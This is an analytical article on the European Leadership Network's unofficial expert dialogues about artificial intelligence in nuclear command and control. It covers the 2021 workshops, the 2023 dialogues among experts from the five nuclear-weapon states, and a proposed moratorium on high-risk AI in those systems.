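# The European Leadership Network's unofficial dialogues on AI and strategic stability

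## What the European Leadership Network is and how unofficial nuclear talks work

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based charity that brings together former and serving ministers, diplomats, military officers and security experts to discuss how Europe can avoid war, above all nuclear war. Since January 2021 it has also held private meetings on how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Experts from Russia and China took part in some of these meetings. Governments paid for much of this work and serving officials joined some of the discussions, but the meetings were not negotiations, and nothing said in them bound any state.

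### The problem behind the meetings

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5. The treaty's members review it at periodic conferences, after meetings of preparatory committees (PrepComs). The ELN presents many of its proposals around these gatherings, which bring together the officials who handle nuclear policy.

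Each of the five runs its arsenal through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people that a state uses to give warning and to order and control its nuclear forces. The worry is that AI in NC3 could weaken strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. The ELN's first report on the subject, *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey, 2021), warned that new technologies in the hands of more actors could increase both incentives.

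Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have used some AI since the Cold War. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) distinguishes these older programs from deep-learning models. The older programs follow fixed rules and work well when their inputs are predictable, while deep-learning models can produce wrong answers with high confidence, and their workings are hard or impossible to trace.

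A hypothetical case shows why that matters. Two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and a model that sifts satellite images for one of them misidentifies fuel trucks as the other's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons. An analyst with a day to check would find the error, but one with ten minutes and no way to see how the model reached its answer may well pass the report up the chain. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, makes this more likely. The leader then puts the country's own nuclear forces on alert and the rival's satellites detect it, so the rival now has a real movement to fear, even though no machine has decided to launch anything.

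### The organisation

The European Leadership Network (ELN) dates from 2011. According to its *About* page, it has its origin in President Obama's 2009 speech in Prague calling for multilateral nuclear disarmament, and its remit soon widened to include unintended war, new military technologies and the lack of dialogue in Europe. The ELN is a company limited by guarantee and a charity registered in England and Wales. Its charitable purposes include research, education and mediation between parties to a conflict, so they cover bringing adversaries together for talks.

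The ELN's staff is much smaller than its network, which has over 450 members. Kersley's *The power of diverse networks* (2025), the ELN's impact report for 2024, covers most of what outsiders need to know about how the organisation operates. The largest part of the network is the Senior Network of political, military, diplomatic and business figures. A second group, for early- and mid-career people from Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, the rest of Europe and North America, had 150 members in 2024, and a third, for young Europeans who work on existential risks, had just over 30. The founders believed that experienced public figures acting together could make as much difference as national governments. That is a large claim, but it rests on the contacts that people such as former defence ministers have.

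The ELN takes no policy positions of its own, and its reports carry a notice that the opinions are the author's. This makes it easier for people who disagree on most issues to belong to the same network. It also means that readers cannot tell how many members or participants would endorse a report's recommendations, for example Saltini's call for a moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3.

Governments supply 55% of the ELN's funding and charitable organisations 45%, according to Kersley, who gives no sums of money. Kersley's incomplete list of funders has two government ministries, the German Federal Foreign Office and the Norwegian foreign ministry. The charitable funders include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that is also a partner in some projects. The work on AI relies heavily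 on government money. The ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies* page names the German Foreign Office first among that project's funders, and the US State Department's arms control bureau supported the 2023 dialogues among P5 experts. Russian and Chinese readers would probably notice that the United States paid for talks covering its own nuclear practice and theirs, though nothing in Saltini's report suggests that the bureau steered the findings.

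The public register reveals little about the ELN's finances. The *European Leadership Network* entry at the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, shows zero income and expenditure for the financial year to 28 February 2025 and lists reporting as overdue. The entry does not explain the zeros, which cannot describe the whole organisation because, by Kersley's count, the ELN hosted 51 events in the last nine months of that year.

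### Three tracks

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981, and the numbering has since become standard. Track 1 means talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks bring together non-officials and officials acting in a personal capacity. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. The United States Institute of Peace, in *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, and NTI define the three in nearly the same words.

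NTI gives nuclear examples of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. A US–China dialogue on nuclear forces, held from 2004 to 2019, was Track 1.5 because it brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving government and military officials. NTI's own dialogue on cyber threats to American and Russian nuclear weapons was a Track 2 dialogue among experts from the two countries.

Officials who take part can test an idea on a foreign counterpart and report the response to their ministry themselves. Jennifer Staats, one of the USIP specialists, points out that leaving officials out can make for a more open conversation, because nobody has a government line to defend, but somebody then has to get the ideas to them. The best-known success, the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, began as Track 2 and finished as Track 1. Staats's colleague Johnny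 Walsh cautions that unofficial talks almost always reach a point where governments must take over. He adds that meetings once called academic exchanges are now often called Track 2.

### How a private meeting is supposed to reach a government

The organiser of an unofficial dialogue starts by looking for people who know their government's thinking and whom that government will listen to afterwards. The European Leadership Network's *Contact Group on Russia-West Relations*, a small standing group that dates from 2017, chose parliamentarians, diplomats and strategic advisers on roughly this basis, with Russians balancing members from the rest of Europe.

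The organiser then promises not to attribute remarks, because an official who publicly departs from the agreed line makes news and may end their career. Participants come to learn which parts of the other side's line are firm and which are not, and officials can tell them this in private.

Afterwards the ELN usually publishes a summary written by its own staff, which either omits participants' names or doesn't link them to opinions. A note from European Leadership Network (2019) on a Contact Group meeting identifies its guest speaker only as a leading Russian academic, and states that the text does not necessarily represent any member's view. Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey (2021), in *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control*, report that 78 people attended the first day of a workshop that March and 69 attended the second, but attribute the points of agreement only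 to "participants". Kubiak and colleagues appended a list of participants to their report on the January 2021 workshop, but the report's quotations are anonymous.

A summary without attribution can leave readers unable to tell who agreed with whom. An agreement between an American and a Russian on limits to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be worth knowing about, unlike one among twenty Europeans who already held the same view.

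In the last step, which USIP's Rosarie Tucci calls transfer, participants pass what they learned to officials in confidential briefings and memos, or to the public in speeches and articles. ELN staff do some of this themselves. Alice Saltini, who wrote the P5 report, for instance, regularly briefs foreign ministries, NATO and the European Union's diplomatic service, according to her profile at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

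Kersley sets out how the ELN expects its work to reduce nuclear risk. The ELN does research, drafts recommendations, briefs governments and convenes dialogues. Its proposals are meant to inform debates inside governments and lead nuclear-weapon states to adopt measures that reduce risk. These include hotlines, the use of AI to model ways out of a crisis, and fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, mistaken or accidental nuclear use. The intended result is that nuclear weapons no longer pose an existential threat.

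Outsiders can verify some of the ELN's activities. Its reports, the names of its main funders and the dates of many of its meetings are public, and the State Department published a US official's speech at an ELN event during the 2024 PrepCom. The effects of this work are harder to verify. Kersley writes that representatives of states have cited ELN material in international forums, but does not name the states or the occasions, so nobody can look the statements up. The private briefings leave no public record. Kersley also identifies no measure that a nuclear-weapon state adopted because of an ELN meeting. This doesn't prove that the meetings failed, since a ministry that picked up an idea in a confidential conversation has little reason to announce it. But the most important claim, that the meetings influence governments, rests on the word of the ELN, which benefits from it.

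### The Russia-West dialogues

The ELN's longest experience of talks across a political divide is with Russia. These talks concern arms control and European security in general, not AI, but they are the clearest example of the format.

Before 2022 such meetings could be large, look official and even take place in Russia. In September 2017 the ELN and the German Foreign Office held a conference in Berlin. *Making Conventional Arms Control Fit for the 21st Century* (Kulesa, 2017) labels it Track 1.5. More than 150 people came, including representatives of most states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the German foreign minister gave the opening speech. In April 2019 the Contact Group met in St Petersburg with support from a think tank, the Russian International Affairs Council, according to an ELN record from the time.

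The contacts continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but where and how they took place changed. That May, the Contact Group's Russian, Ukrainian and other European members met over Zoom. The European Leadership Network's *Scenario-building workshop* (2024) describes an October 2023 meeting in Istanbul, held in partnership with the German Hanns Seidel Foundation, where experts from Ukraine, Russia and wider Europe discussed possible outcomes of the war. Kersley reports that in 2024 senior experts from Europe and the United States, including Russians, Ukrainians and Turks, held Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues "in various formats". The Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund funded these dialogues. Kersley gives no names, dates or number of meetings.

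Kersley attributes the difficulty to the war, which made discussions between states on arms control and nuclear risk more sensitive and more urgent. Such talks probably also became rarer, though the evidence is thin. Kersley calls the ELN one of very few institutes in Europe, and sometimes the only one, able to keep these channels open, but this is the ELN's description of itself and isn't based on a count of institutes.

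On 25 March 2025 the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation declared the ELN's activities "undesirable". It accused the ELN of promoting NATO expansion and an anti-Russian agenda, and pointed to money from NATO, the British and Finnish foreign ministries and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. The ELN itself lists the Böll foundation among the funders of its technology project, and works on another project within a NATO science programme. According to *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), a Russian who takes part in such an organisation's activities risks a fine for a first offence and up to four years in prison for a repeat offence. The day after the designation, the ELN suspended the membership of Russian citizens living in Russia, according to its *Senior Network* page. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP),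 which had received the same designation five days before the ELN, said that the decision complicated international dialogue.

In October 2025 Kersley still wrote that the ELN could bring Russian voices into its discussions. Russians abroad can stay members, but experts in Moscow, who are the ones with a ministry to brief, now have to consider a criminal statute before attending.

### What the ELN calls its meetings

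It would be easy to file all of the ELN's work on AI under "Track 2", but its own documents do not do so.

| Date | Subject | The ELN's own term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | New technologies and nuclear decisions | Pilot workshop |
| March 2021 | New technologies and arms control | Workshop, closed-door meeting |
| 2023 | AI in the NC3 of the P5 | Confidential dialogues, workshops |
| 2024 | Russia-West relations | Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues |
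| 2024 | Fail-safe reviews (London and Paris) | Track 1.5 dialogues |
| October 2024 | AI tools that simulate nuclear crises | Workshop |

Saltini uses "track-2" only for talks that the nuclear-weapon states should encourage in future, on technical matters such as assuring human oversight. The January 2021 workshop mixed former decision-makers with current officials, as Track 1.5 talks do. But the posts that the ELN lists for its senior participants, such as NATO secretary-general and the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, are mostly Western, and a discussion among people from one side is not diplomacy on any track. The 2023 meetings, which included experts from all five nuclear-weapon states, come closer to Track 2 in substance than anything else the ELN has done on AI.

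## 2021 to 2022: the first workshops on new technologies and nuclear decisions

In 2020 the ELN started a project on how new technologies affect nuclear decisions when several come into use at once. It calls these emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). Researchers had already written a great deal about how AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles might each affect nuclear deterrence, but much less about their combined effects.

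The reason to study these technologies together is that one can create a weakness that another exploits. A deepfake (a fabricated but convincing recording) of a foreign president is a nuisance if an aide can call the president's office to check it, but it could be disastrous if a cyberattack has cut the line. A study of deepfakes alone would probably miss this risk.

Partner organizations did much of the work on the project's four strands. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the literature. The Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm, turned data on technological trends into scenarios for experienced officials to discuss. According to the European Leadership Network, the Council on Strategic Risks led the search for methods that could help leaders cope with complexity, and the Arms Control Association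 led the work on arms control.

### What the existing research said

The literature review was meant as the project's baseline, but it came out in February 2021, after the first workshop. *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War* (Roberts, 2021) introduces a bibliography of about 75 English-language works available by the end of 2020. The compilers favoured works that looked at several technologies together and made a clear claim about strategic stability. They stopped looking for examples of an argument once they had one or two, so the bibliography shows which arguments exist but not which view most experts hold.

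Brad Roberts, the Livermore centre's director, also wrote a fairly critical assessment of this literature, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*. Roberts (2021) complains that few studies examine how technologies interact, although policymakers have to deal with them all at once. He adds that many authors assume new technologies are dangerous when they ought to show it.

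The claims that Roberts collected contradict each other too. Better targeting could tempt a state to strike first, while better protection for the other side's weapons would make such a strike less likely to succeed. A conventional war could turn nuclear because some satellites and communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on the conventional forces looks like an attack on the nuclear ones. But new non-nuclear weapons could also give leaders a way to respond without nuclear weapons. Roberts quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wrote in 2019 that he expected AI to have a modest effect on wars between states unless it reached "truly science fiction levels", an exception that sounds less remote in 2026 than it did then.

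The ELN planned a similar study of Russian and Chinese writing. The Chinese review, *Emerging and disruptive technologies, nuclear risk, and strategic stability* (Su and Yuan, 2022), appeared in December 2022 and relied mainly on a large database of Chinese journals, newspapers and research papers. Su and Yuan found many studies of single technologies but few of how they interact, as in the English literature. Chinese authors mostly described other countries' programmes rather than China's own, and often took their definitions from Western sources. They seldom discussed confidence-building measures or crisis management, so anyone preparing for talks with Chinese experts would have found little published material on what China might accept.

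No matching Russian review seems to have appeared. The nearest equivalent is the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography that covers only AI and belongs to the later project on the P5.

### The pilot workshop, January 2021

The ELN and the Oracle Partnership held the pilot workshop on Zoom on 15 January 2021. They chose six technologies: drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology. The organisers studied how these were developing by searching the world's patent databases, and the web for product launches and promotional material from the previous five years. Such a search is a reasonable way to find out what companies hope to build but a weaker guide to what works, because a patent does not require a finished product and advertisers exaggerate.

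The organisers asked participants to imagine they were the group that decides on nuclear use in a mature, Western-style democracy. In the scenario, an autocratic nuclear-armed state has attacked their country, the conflict threatens to escalate, and they must consider their nuclear options. Kubiak and colleagues published one example of how events could unfold from there.

The scenario begins when an unknown non-state group causes two satellites to collide. The collision sets off others, and much of the world's space capability is lost. Nobody is sure who was responsible or whether the other major powers have lost as much, and forces go on alert.

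To replace the lost sensors and communications, the military launches drones that have never been proven in use, and it brings attack drones to higher readiness. The drones take time to deploy, and during this gap either side may think that it or its rival has an advantage. Once deployed, the drones send far more information than anyone has practised handling, so the decision-makers need AI to sort, rank and display it.

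Malware now corrupts the AI and the communications systems. Drones that have lost contact with their operators switch to full autonomy and may already be fighting the other side's drones. The leaders are watching a screen and cannot tell whether what they see is true. They may conclude that they are under attack and losing, and retaliate.

At this point in the scenario, the adversary's intentions matter more than its weapons, and it makes sense to talk to its leaders. But someone has made deepfakes, so several versions of the leaders appear, all convincing and able to hold a logical conversation. Events finally move too fast for humans to make decisions, and the scenario ends with the words "Complexity has defeated us". Quantum technology, the sixth on the organisers' list, plays no part in the published version.

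The discussion afterwards was less apocalyptic. Some participants thought the greatest danger was nuclear use through misinterpretation or miscalculation, probably growing out of a conventional war. They worried especially about shorter-range and lower-yield weapons, which might be harder to shield from the effects of new technology. If nothing could make these weapons safe enough, the report suggests, states may have to consider removing the risk altogether. The group also wanted a human in the loop, meaning a person must make or approve the decision to use nuclear weapons. The more experienced members believed governments could deal with these problems given enough political will or pressure.

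The number of participants is unclear. The report's annex lists nine under the words "Decision-makers included", including Curtis Scaparrotti, a former supreme commander of NATO forces in Europe, and Franklin Miller, who worked on nuclear policy in George W. Bush's White House. Andrey Kortunov, then head of the Russian International Affairs Council, is the only Russian, and the list has no Chinese participant. The ELN's project page, however, refers to 20 former high-level practitioners and mentions NATO secretaries-general, none of whom is in the annex. Even with the nine organisers, whom the annex lists separately, the total is only 18.

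The annex is most likely incomplete. According to the report's introduction, current officials took part, but the annex lists all nine people under a former post or a think tank job. The ELN has not explained the difference, and the published list names only nine participants, not 20.

Although Kortunov took part, the pilot was not a dialogue with Russia, because the exercise put everyone on the side of a Western democracy. At the ELN's Russia-West meetings, organisers asked Russians for a Russian view. The pilot could show how Kortunov reacted to the scenario, but it was poorly suited to showing how Moscow would react.

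### The arms control workshop, March 2021

The second workshop, on 22 and 23 March 2021, was much larger, with 78 people on its first day. The German Federal Foreign Office was its partner and funder. Mishra and colleagues say the participants came from all around the world but do not list them, so their report does not show whether any Russians or Chinese attended.

The first of four panels covered the challenges new technologies pose for arms control. Participants discussed hypersonic missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A state that sees one coming cannot tell which kind it carries and may assume it is nuclear. Participants doubted that the United States and Russia would agree on limits while the technology was still changing. The second panel discussed combinations of technologies and recommended that leaders rehearse extreme scenarios.

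A third panel asked what nuclear decision-makers could learn from business. Financial executives also make important decisions with too much information, and biotechnology firms must protect automated production lines from sabotage, much as states must protect their command systems. These comparisons are limited because a bank can learn from thousands of bad trades, while no leader has experienced a nuclear exchange.

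The fourth panel, the most optimistic, considered how new technologies could help verify agreements, for instance by searching images for missile transports or tracking nuclear material on a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter). Rivals could also exchange data in a tamper-proof form without revealing how they collected it.

The report ends with six policy takeaways:

1. The United States should strengthen its strategic stability dialogue with Russia and also hold one with China, and the P5 should discuss their nuclear postures.
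2. Humans must keep control of nuclear decisions.
3. Arms control should cover new technologies, with the help of the private sector.
4. States should agree not to launch massive cyberattacks on each other's command and control systems, and should keep nuclear and conventional systems apart as far as possible.
5. Political leaders need to know more about nuclear weapons and new technologies.
6. Governments should start a political process to find solutions, because technical fixes will not be enough.

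The second takeaway is the most important for AI, and the participants did not resolve it. They agreed unanimously that losing human control over nuclear decisions could be disastrous. But they worried that people might be unable to keep up with the flow of information, and the account of the second panel contains the stronger prediction that human beings "cannot and will not cope". If both concerns are right, a person could remain in the loop without real control, because they would have no time to examine the choice they were approving.

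Participants proposed two main responses to this. Some wanted the nuclear-weapon states to agree to shield nuclear decision-making from AI. Such an agreement could keep AI out of the final decision, but the leader might still depend on warnings and intelligence already filtered by AI. Others wanted more training for leaders and closer contact between them and the people who design the technology. Training would help a leader know when to distrust a machine, but it cannot give the leader more than ten minutes to decide.

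A later study suggests that the problem is real but narrower than the workshop implied. In *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, published by the ELN, Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) expect leaders to deliberate before nuclear decisions unless there is no time, for example because an attack is already under way. Much of the conflict between speed and control therefore arises when waiting seems too dangerous. Forces that can survive a first strike make waiting less dangerous without any improvement in AI.

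### The younger experts' workshop, September 2021

In September 2021 the ELN put similar questions to people early in their careers. Its partners were the Oracle Partnership, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank. Two networks of younger experts also helped. The participants assessed the risks that EDTs pose for nuclear decisions and then discussed ways to reduce them.

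Much of what they concluded would have been familiar to the senior group, such as the need for open lines of communication and ways out of a crisis. But the European Leadership Network's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021) also lists risks that are less prominent in the January report, including cultural bias, pressure from the public at home, and the use of technologies before they are ready.

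The senior group strongly wanted to keep a human in the loop, but the younger experts pointed out that people may not know whether they are in the loop at all. This extends the March problem, because an officer who believes they are making a decision has no reason to object that a machine has already made it. The younger experts also warned against assuming that everybody wants to reduce risks. Their warning casts doubt on the senior practitioners' confidence that political will would eventually bring solutions, because a state that benefits from frightening its rivals may not want a solution.

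The ELN attributes the new perspective to the younger experts not having been deeply involved in nuclear decision-making. That may be right, but the two groups met eight months apart, and a few differences between two summaries are weak evidence of a generational divide. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making*, a short account by one of the funders, concludes more broadly that nuclear deterrence remains "a precarious endeavor", though one workshop could hardly establish that.

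### What the workshops could establish

The ELN says on its project page that the pilot "validated assumptions" that technological complexity would create uncertainty and compress the time for decisions. This overstates the result. The organisers wrote a worst-case scenario in which leaders have too little time and cannot trust their information, and the participants agreed that this would be a serious problem. Their agreement has some value as evidence because several had held senior military or nuclear posts, but it does not show that a real crisis would go the same way.

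The scenario also includes no estimate of how likely any of this is. If, for illustration, five more things had to go wrong after the satellite collision, and each had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real odds, and other chains of events could lead to the same result, so a low figure for this one would not be especially reassuring.

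The scenario is more useful for finding places where someone could break the chain of events. Engineers could design drones to return to base when they lose contact. Kubiak and colleagues mention personal identification codes for nuclear decision-makers and a resilient communications system between governments. The codes could help expose the deepfaked leaders. These measures may be worth having even if the full scenario is very unlikely.

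The pilot's scenario also leaves out most of the politics. Durkalec and colleagues, who worked at the Livermore laboratory but were not speaking for the US government, tried to correct for this by considering five decisions in an escalating war, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to start an all-out nuclear war. They argue that the same combination of technologies could encourage nuclear use at one point and restraint at another, and that some weapons would be used up or destroyed as the war went on. They doubt that technology alone would determine these decisions, because leaders also respond to political aims, military needs, fear and humiliation. Their view is also an untested judgement, but it is more careful than the worst case.

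The March summary has a different weakness. Its unanimous finding is that losing human control could be disastrous, which almost any group would accept. The proposal to shield nuclear decisions from AI is more informative because people disagree about it, but the summary attributes it only to "some".

### Official use

The ELN's accounts of the three workshops do not identify any official document from 2021 or 2022 that used the workshops' results. One may exist, but similar wording alone would not show that it used them. When the ELN released the March report on 17 June 2021, Mishra and colleagues presented it alongside that week's NATO and G7 statements and the New Atlantic Charter, a joint US-British declaration, all of which mentioned emerging technologies. Those texts were already public, so they cannot have drawn on the published report.

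The draft final document of the 2022 NPT Review Conference, which was never adopted, would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to better understand and reduce the vulnerabilities that disruptive technologies create for nuclear weapons. According to *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, a King's College London paper, this was the only one of the draft's 27 references to technology that dealt with such risks. The commitment resembled the ELN's advice, but diplomats could have thought of it themselves or taken it from any of the nearly 300 publications on these technologies that had appeared by then, according to one count that Roberts cites.

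The workshops may have had some undocumented influence. One stated aim of the March meeting was to improve the understanding of government and military participants, and the German Foreign Office, as co-host, could learn what was said without a published report. The effect on the ELN's own work is easier to see, because it later based its self-assessment framework for states on the pilot's six technologies, with only small changes of wording.

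## 2023 to early 2024: confidential dialogues among experts from the five nuclear-weapon states

Participants in the January 2021 workshop looked at nuclear decisions from inside an imaginary Western democracy. In 2023 the ELN brought in experts from all of the P5 and asked how each state sees the use of AI in NC3. The project, called "Examining the impact of artificial intelligence on strategic stability: European and P5 perspectives", had State Department funding.

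### How the project worked

The ELN began by commissioning four literature reviews on Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking about AI and nuclear weapons, because most of the published work on AI in NC3 concerned the United States. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su 2023), by Fei Su of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), annotates the Chinese-language literature and gives a preliminary analysis. Oleg Shakirov wrote the Russian review, relying mainly on Russian military journals for the parts on early warning and command. *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini 2023) draws on defence ministry papers and the work of independent experts. The fourth review was the ELN's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Nobody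 wrote an American review, so Saltini used open US documents to cover American thinking.

At a first workshop, the reviewers presented their findings and the group looked for common ground. A second workshop brought together experts from all five states, including analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies. They took part in two tabletop exercises, which are discussions where participants play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. In both, the players believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. This is sensible to rehearse because a government will react to what it thinks its rival has, even if it is mistaken.

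The ELN published the results on 13 November 2023, and the names of at least three reviewers are public. The dates and locations of the two workshops are not, nor are the participants' names, their total number or how many came from each country. Saltini refers to "a series of confidential dialogues" but describes only these two workshops, so there may have been other conversations. A Russian expert had good reason in 2023 to stay anonymous at a meeting that the US government was paying for, but without a count by country, readers cannot tell how many Russians were among the "experts from all P5 states".

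### The two exercises

Two of Saltini's five observations about the exercises concern information overload and confirmation bias. AI gives leaders more data than they can use in a crisis, and many participants fell back on traditional systems for early warning and data analysis. People also tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, so a leader inclined to escalate would readily accept an aggressive recommendation that a reluctant leader would ignore.

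Saltini also saw automation bias, particularly among younger participants, and suggests they may trust AI more because they are more familiar with technology. Participants often asked for AI whose reasoning they could follow, since it may become clear only after a crisis whether a system was reliable. They also wanted separate early-warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data.

Oddly, many participants avoided the AI while others trusted it too much. Confirmation bias could explain both, if people accepted the AI's output when it suited them and went back to radar screens when it didn't, but we can't tell without numbers. The points about interpretability and separate warning systems are what participants thought governments should do, rather than findings about behaviour.

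The age difference is the weakest of these observations. Suppose four of twenty players were young, and three of those four accepted the AI's warning. If one of the three had rejected it, the rate would have fallen from 75% to 50%. The younger players may also have had different roles, such as analyst instead of president. And accepting a warning is a bias only if the warning did not deserve trust, which readers cannot judge because the ELN has not published the scenarios.

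It would have helped to have a comparison group, with half the players receiving the same warning from a human analyst. If both halves had accepted it equally often, that would have shown that their trust did not depend on the warning coming from a machine. Saltini does not report any such comparison. Tabletop exercises seldom include one because their usual purpose is to get people thinking, which is fine as long as nobody treats the results as measurements.

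Confidentiality does not explain the missing scenarios. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The Tsinghua center's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) names no participants but outlines two scenarios, including one in which a military AI system misidentifies civilian ships. Participants also worried about automation bias and machines speeding up decisions, which is some evidence that the ELN's concerns were not limited to its own group.

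The advice to keep warning systems separate is the strongest, because it does not depend on how anyone behaved in the exercises. If a satellite and a radar both feed the same model, a fault in that model can corrupt both warnings, and an officer comparing them will see two sources that agree.

### Where the five states agreed and differed

Most of what Saltini reports about the five states comes from the literature reviews and open documents, not from the workshops. This is easy to miss because the executive summary mentions the confidential dialogues just before listing the main findings.

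On this evidence, all five see AI as useful for early warning, surveillance, secure communications and supporting decisions. All five fear that a rival will get there first, and all recognise that operators may trust false or manipulated data. None wants to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons completely. Even here Saltini is inferring a common position from separate texts, some of which do not mention nuclear weapons. They differ more in how clearly their officials have committed themselves to human control:

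| State | Official position in 2023 | What the reviews and open documents add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Humans take the final decision | Interest in AI that gives leaders more time |
| United Kingdom | Humans keep political control of nuclear weapons | Officials do not explicitly link AI to nuclear weapons |
| France | Humans will always have a role in nuclear decisions | AI seems too immature for nuclear doctrine |
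| China | Humans matter in the use of weapons, with no specific nuclear commitment | Informal consensus among experts and some officers that humans decide |
| Russia | Human judgement matters, but its extent is unclear | Analysts want humans at the centre but debate how far AI should go |

All five can accept the phrase "human in the loop" because it can be interpreted in many ways. One government might require an officer to check the raw radar data before passing on a warning. Another might only require the president to approve one of three options drafted by an AI system. Saltini could not establish how far the five interpretations overlap. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This commitment is broad because "informing" seems to include intelligence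 and early warning.

The views of China and Russia were the hardest to determine. Saltini compares what officials and experts in each country have written about five uses of AI, from early warning to targeting. The comparison draws on Chinese official sources for three of the five uses, but relies entirely on experts for Russia. Outsiders can't always tell whether a writer in a Russian military journal is describing policy, arguing for a change in it or speculating. The project's account of the "Russian perspective" therefore reflects the views of Russians who publish on the subject.

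Saltini also tries to infer from each state's doctrine what it might want from AI. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it would presumably value AI that helps its forces detect and survive an attack. Britain depends on submarines and might use AI to protect its communications with them. Russia is especially concerned with keeping its command system working after an attack. These guesses are reasonable, but Saltini doesn't attribute them to any workshop participant.

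The workshop participants stressed that arms control specialists are generally confused about what AI is and how its different types would affect NC3. If they are right, some of the apparent agreement may come from people using "AI" to mean different things.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for SIPRI, still found limited clarity on national positions and on terms such as "human in the loop". Their finding is not fully independent of the ELN's work, since Su wrote the ELN's Chinese review and Wilfred Wan commented on drafts of Saltini's report. SIPRI (2026) later surveyed China, India and the United States, and had to use technical, media and industry reports because official statements were still not clear enough.

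### Saltini's risk framework

Saltini wanted governments to assess particular AI systems instead of arguing about AI in general. The technological part of Saltini's two-part framework covers a model's transparency, its range of tasks, its performance, how it improves with more data and computing power, and its reliability. Reliability includes how prone the model is to confident errors, how vulnerable it is to cyberattack and how much control people have over its behaviour.

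The other part is about where and how a state uses the model. Saltini sorts uses into four levels:

- low impact, such as training or monitoring the health of a system
- moderate impact, such as analysing sensor data
- high impact, such as identifying targets
- very high impact, such as autonomous retaliation

There are also three degrees of autonomy, from automating a single task to operating without human intervention.

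A large language model that suggests courses of action during a crisis is opaque and can make confident errors, and Saltini classes this use as high impact. A program that finds the best route for messages through a communications network is low impact, and it may do only that one job, in a way that engineers can check. The framework ranks the language model well above the routing program, and few people would disagree.

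It is less helpful for cases in between. The scores below are invented, and higher numbers mean more risk. They also cover a third system, an opaque model that analyses sensor data with partial autonomy.

| System | Technology | Area of use | Autonomy | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model suggesting courses of action | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Opaque model analysing sensor data | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
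| Simple program routing messages | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The language model and the sensor model tie if the scores are added, but the sensor model is riskier if they are multiplied. Saltini supplies the categories but no scores, weights or threshold for classing a system as high-risk, and describes the framework as an initial one for states to develop. Two governments could therefore apply it in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

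Some of the categories are debatable too. A program that routes messages is low-impact on an ordinary day, but if it failed during a war, a leader might lose contact with the nuclear forces and suspect an attack. Saltini acknowledges elsewhere in the report that every part of NC3 needs reliable communications.

### The proposed moratorium

Saltini mainly recommended that the five states agree not to put high-risk models, above all large language models, into the most sensitive parts of NC3. The ELN has given two different accounts of when this moratorium would end. In the full report, Saltini says it should last until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks solved, which may never happen. In the ELN's online summary, it lasts until states have developed and agreed a comprehensive risk framework, which diplomats could in principle do in a few years, even if the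 models remained as opaque as before.

A promise would also be hard to verify. A moratorium on missile tests is fairly easy to monitor because missiles are visible, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to see the software in a nuclear command post. Without inspection, states could still find a promise useful as a rule for their own engineers, but it would do less to reassure a rival.

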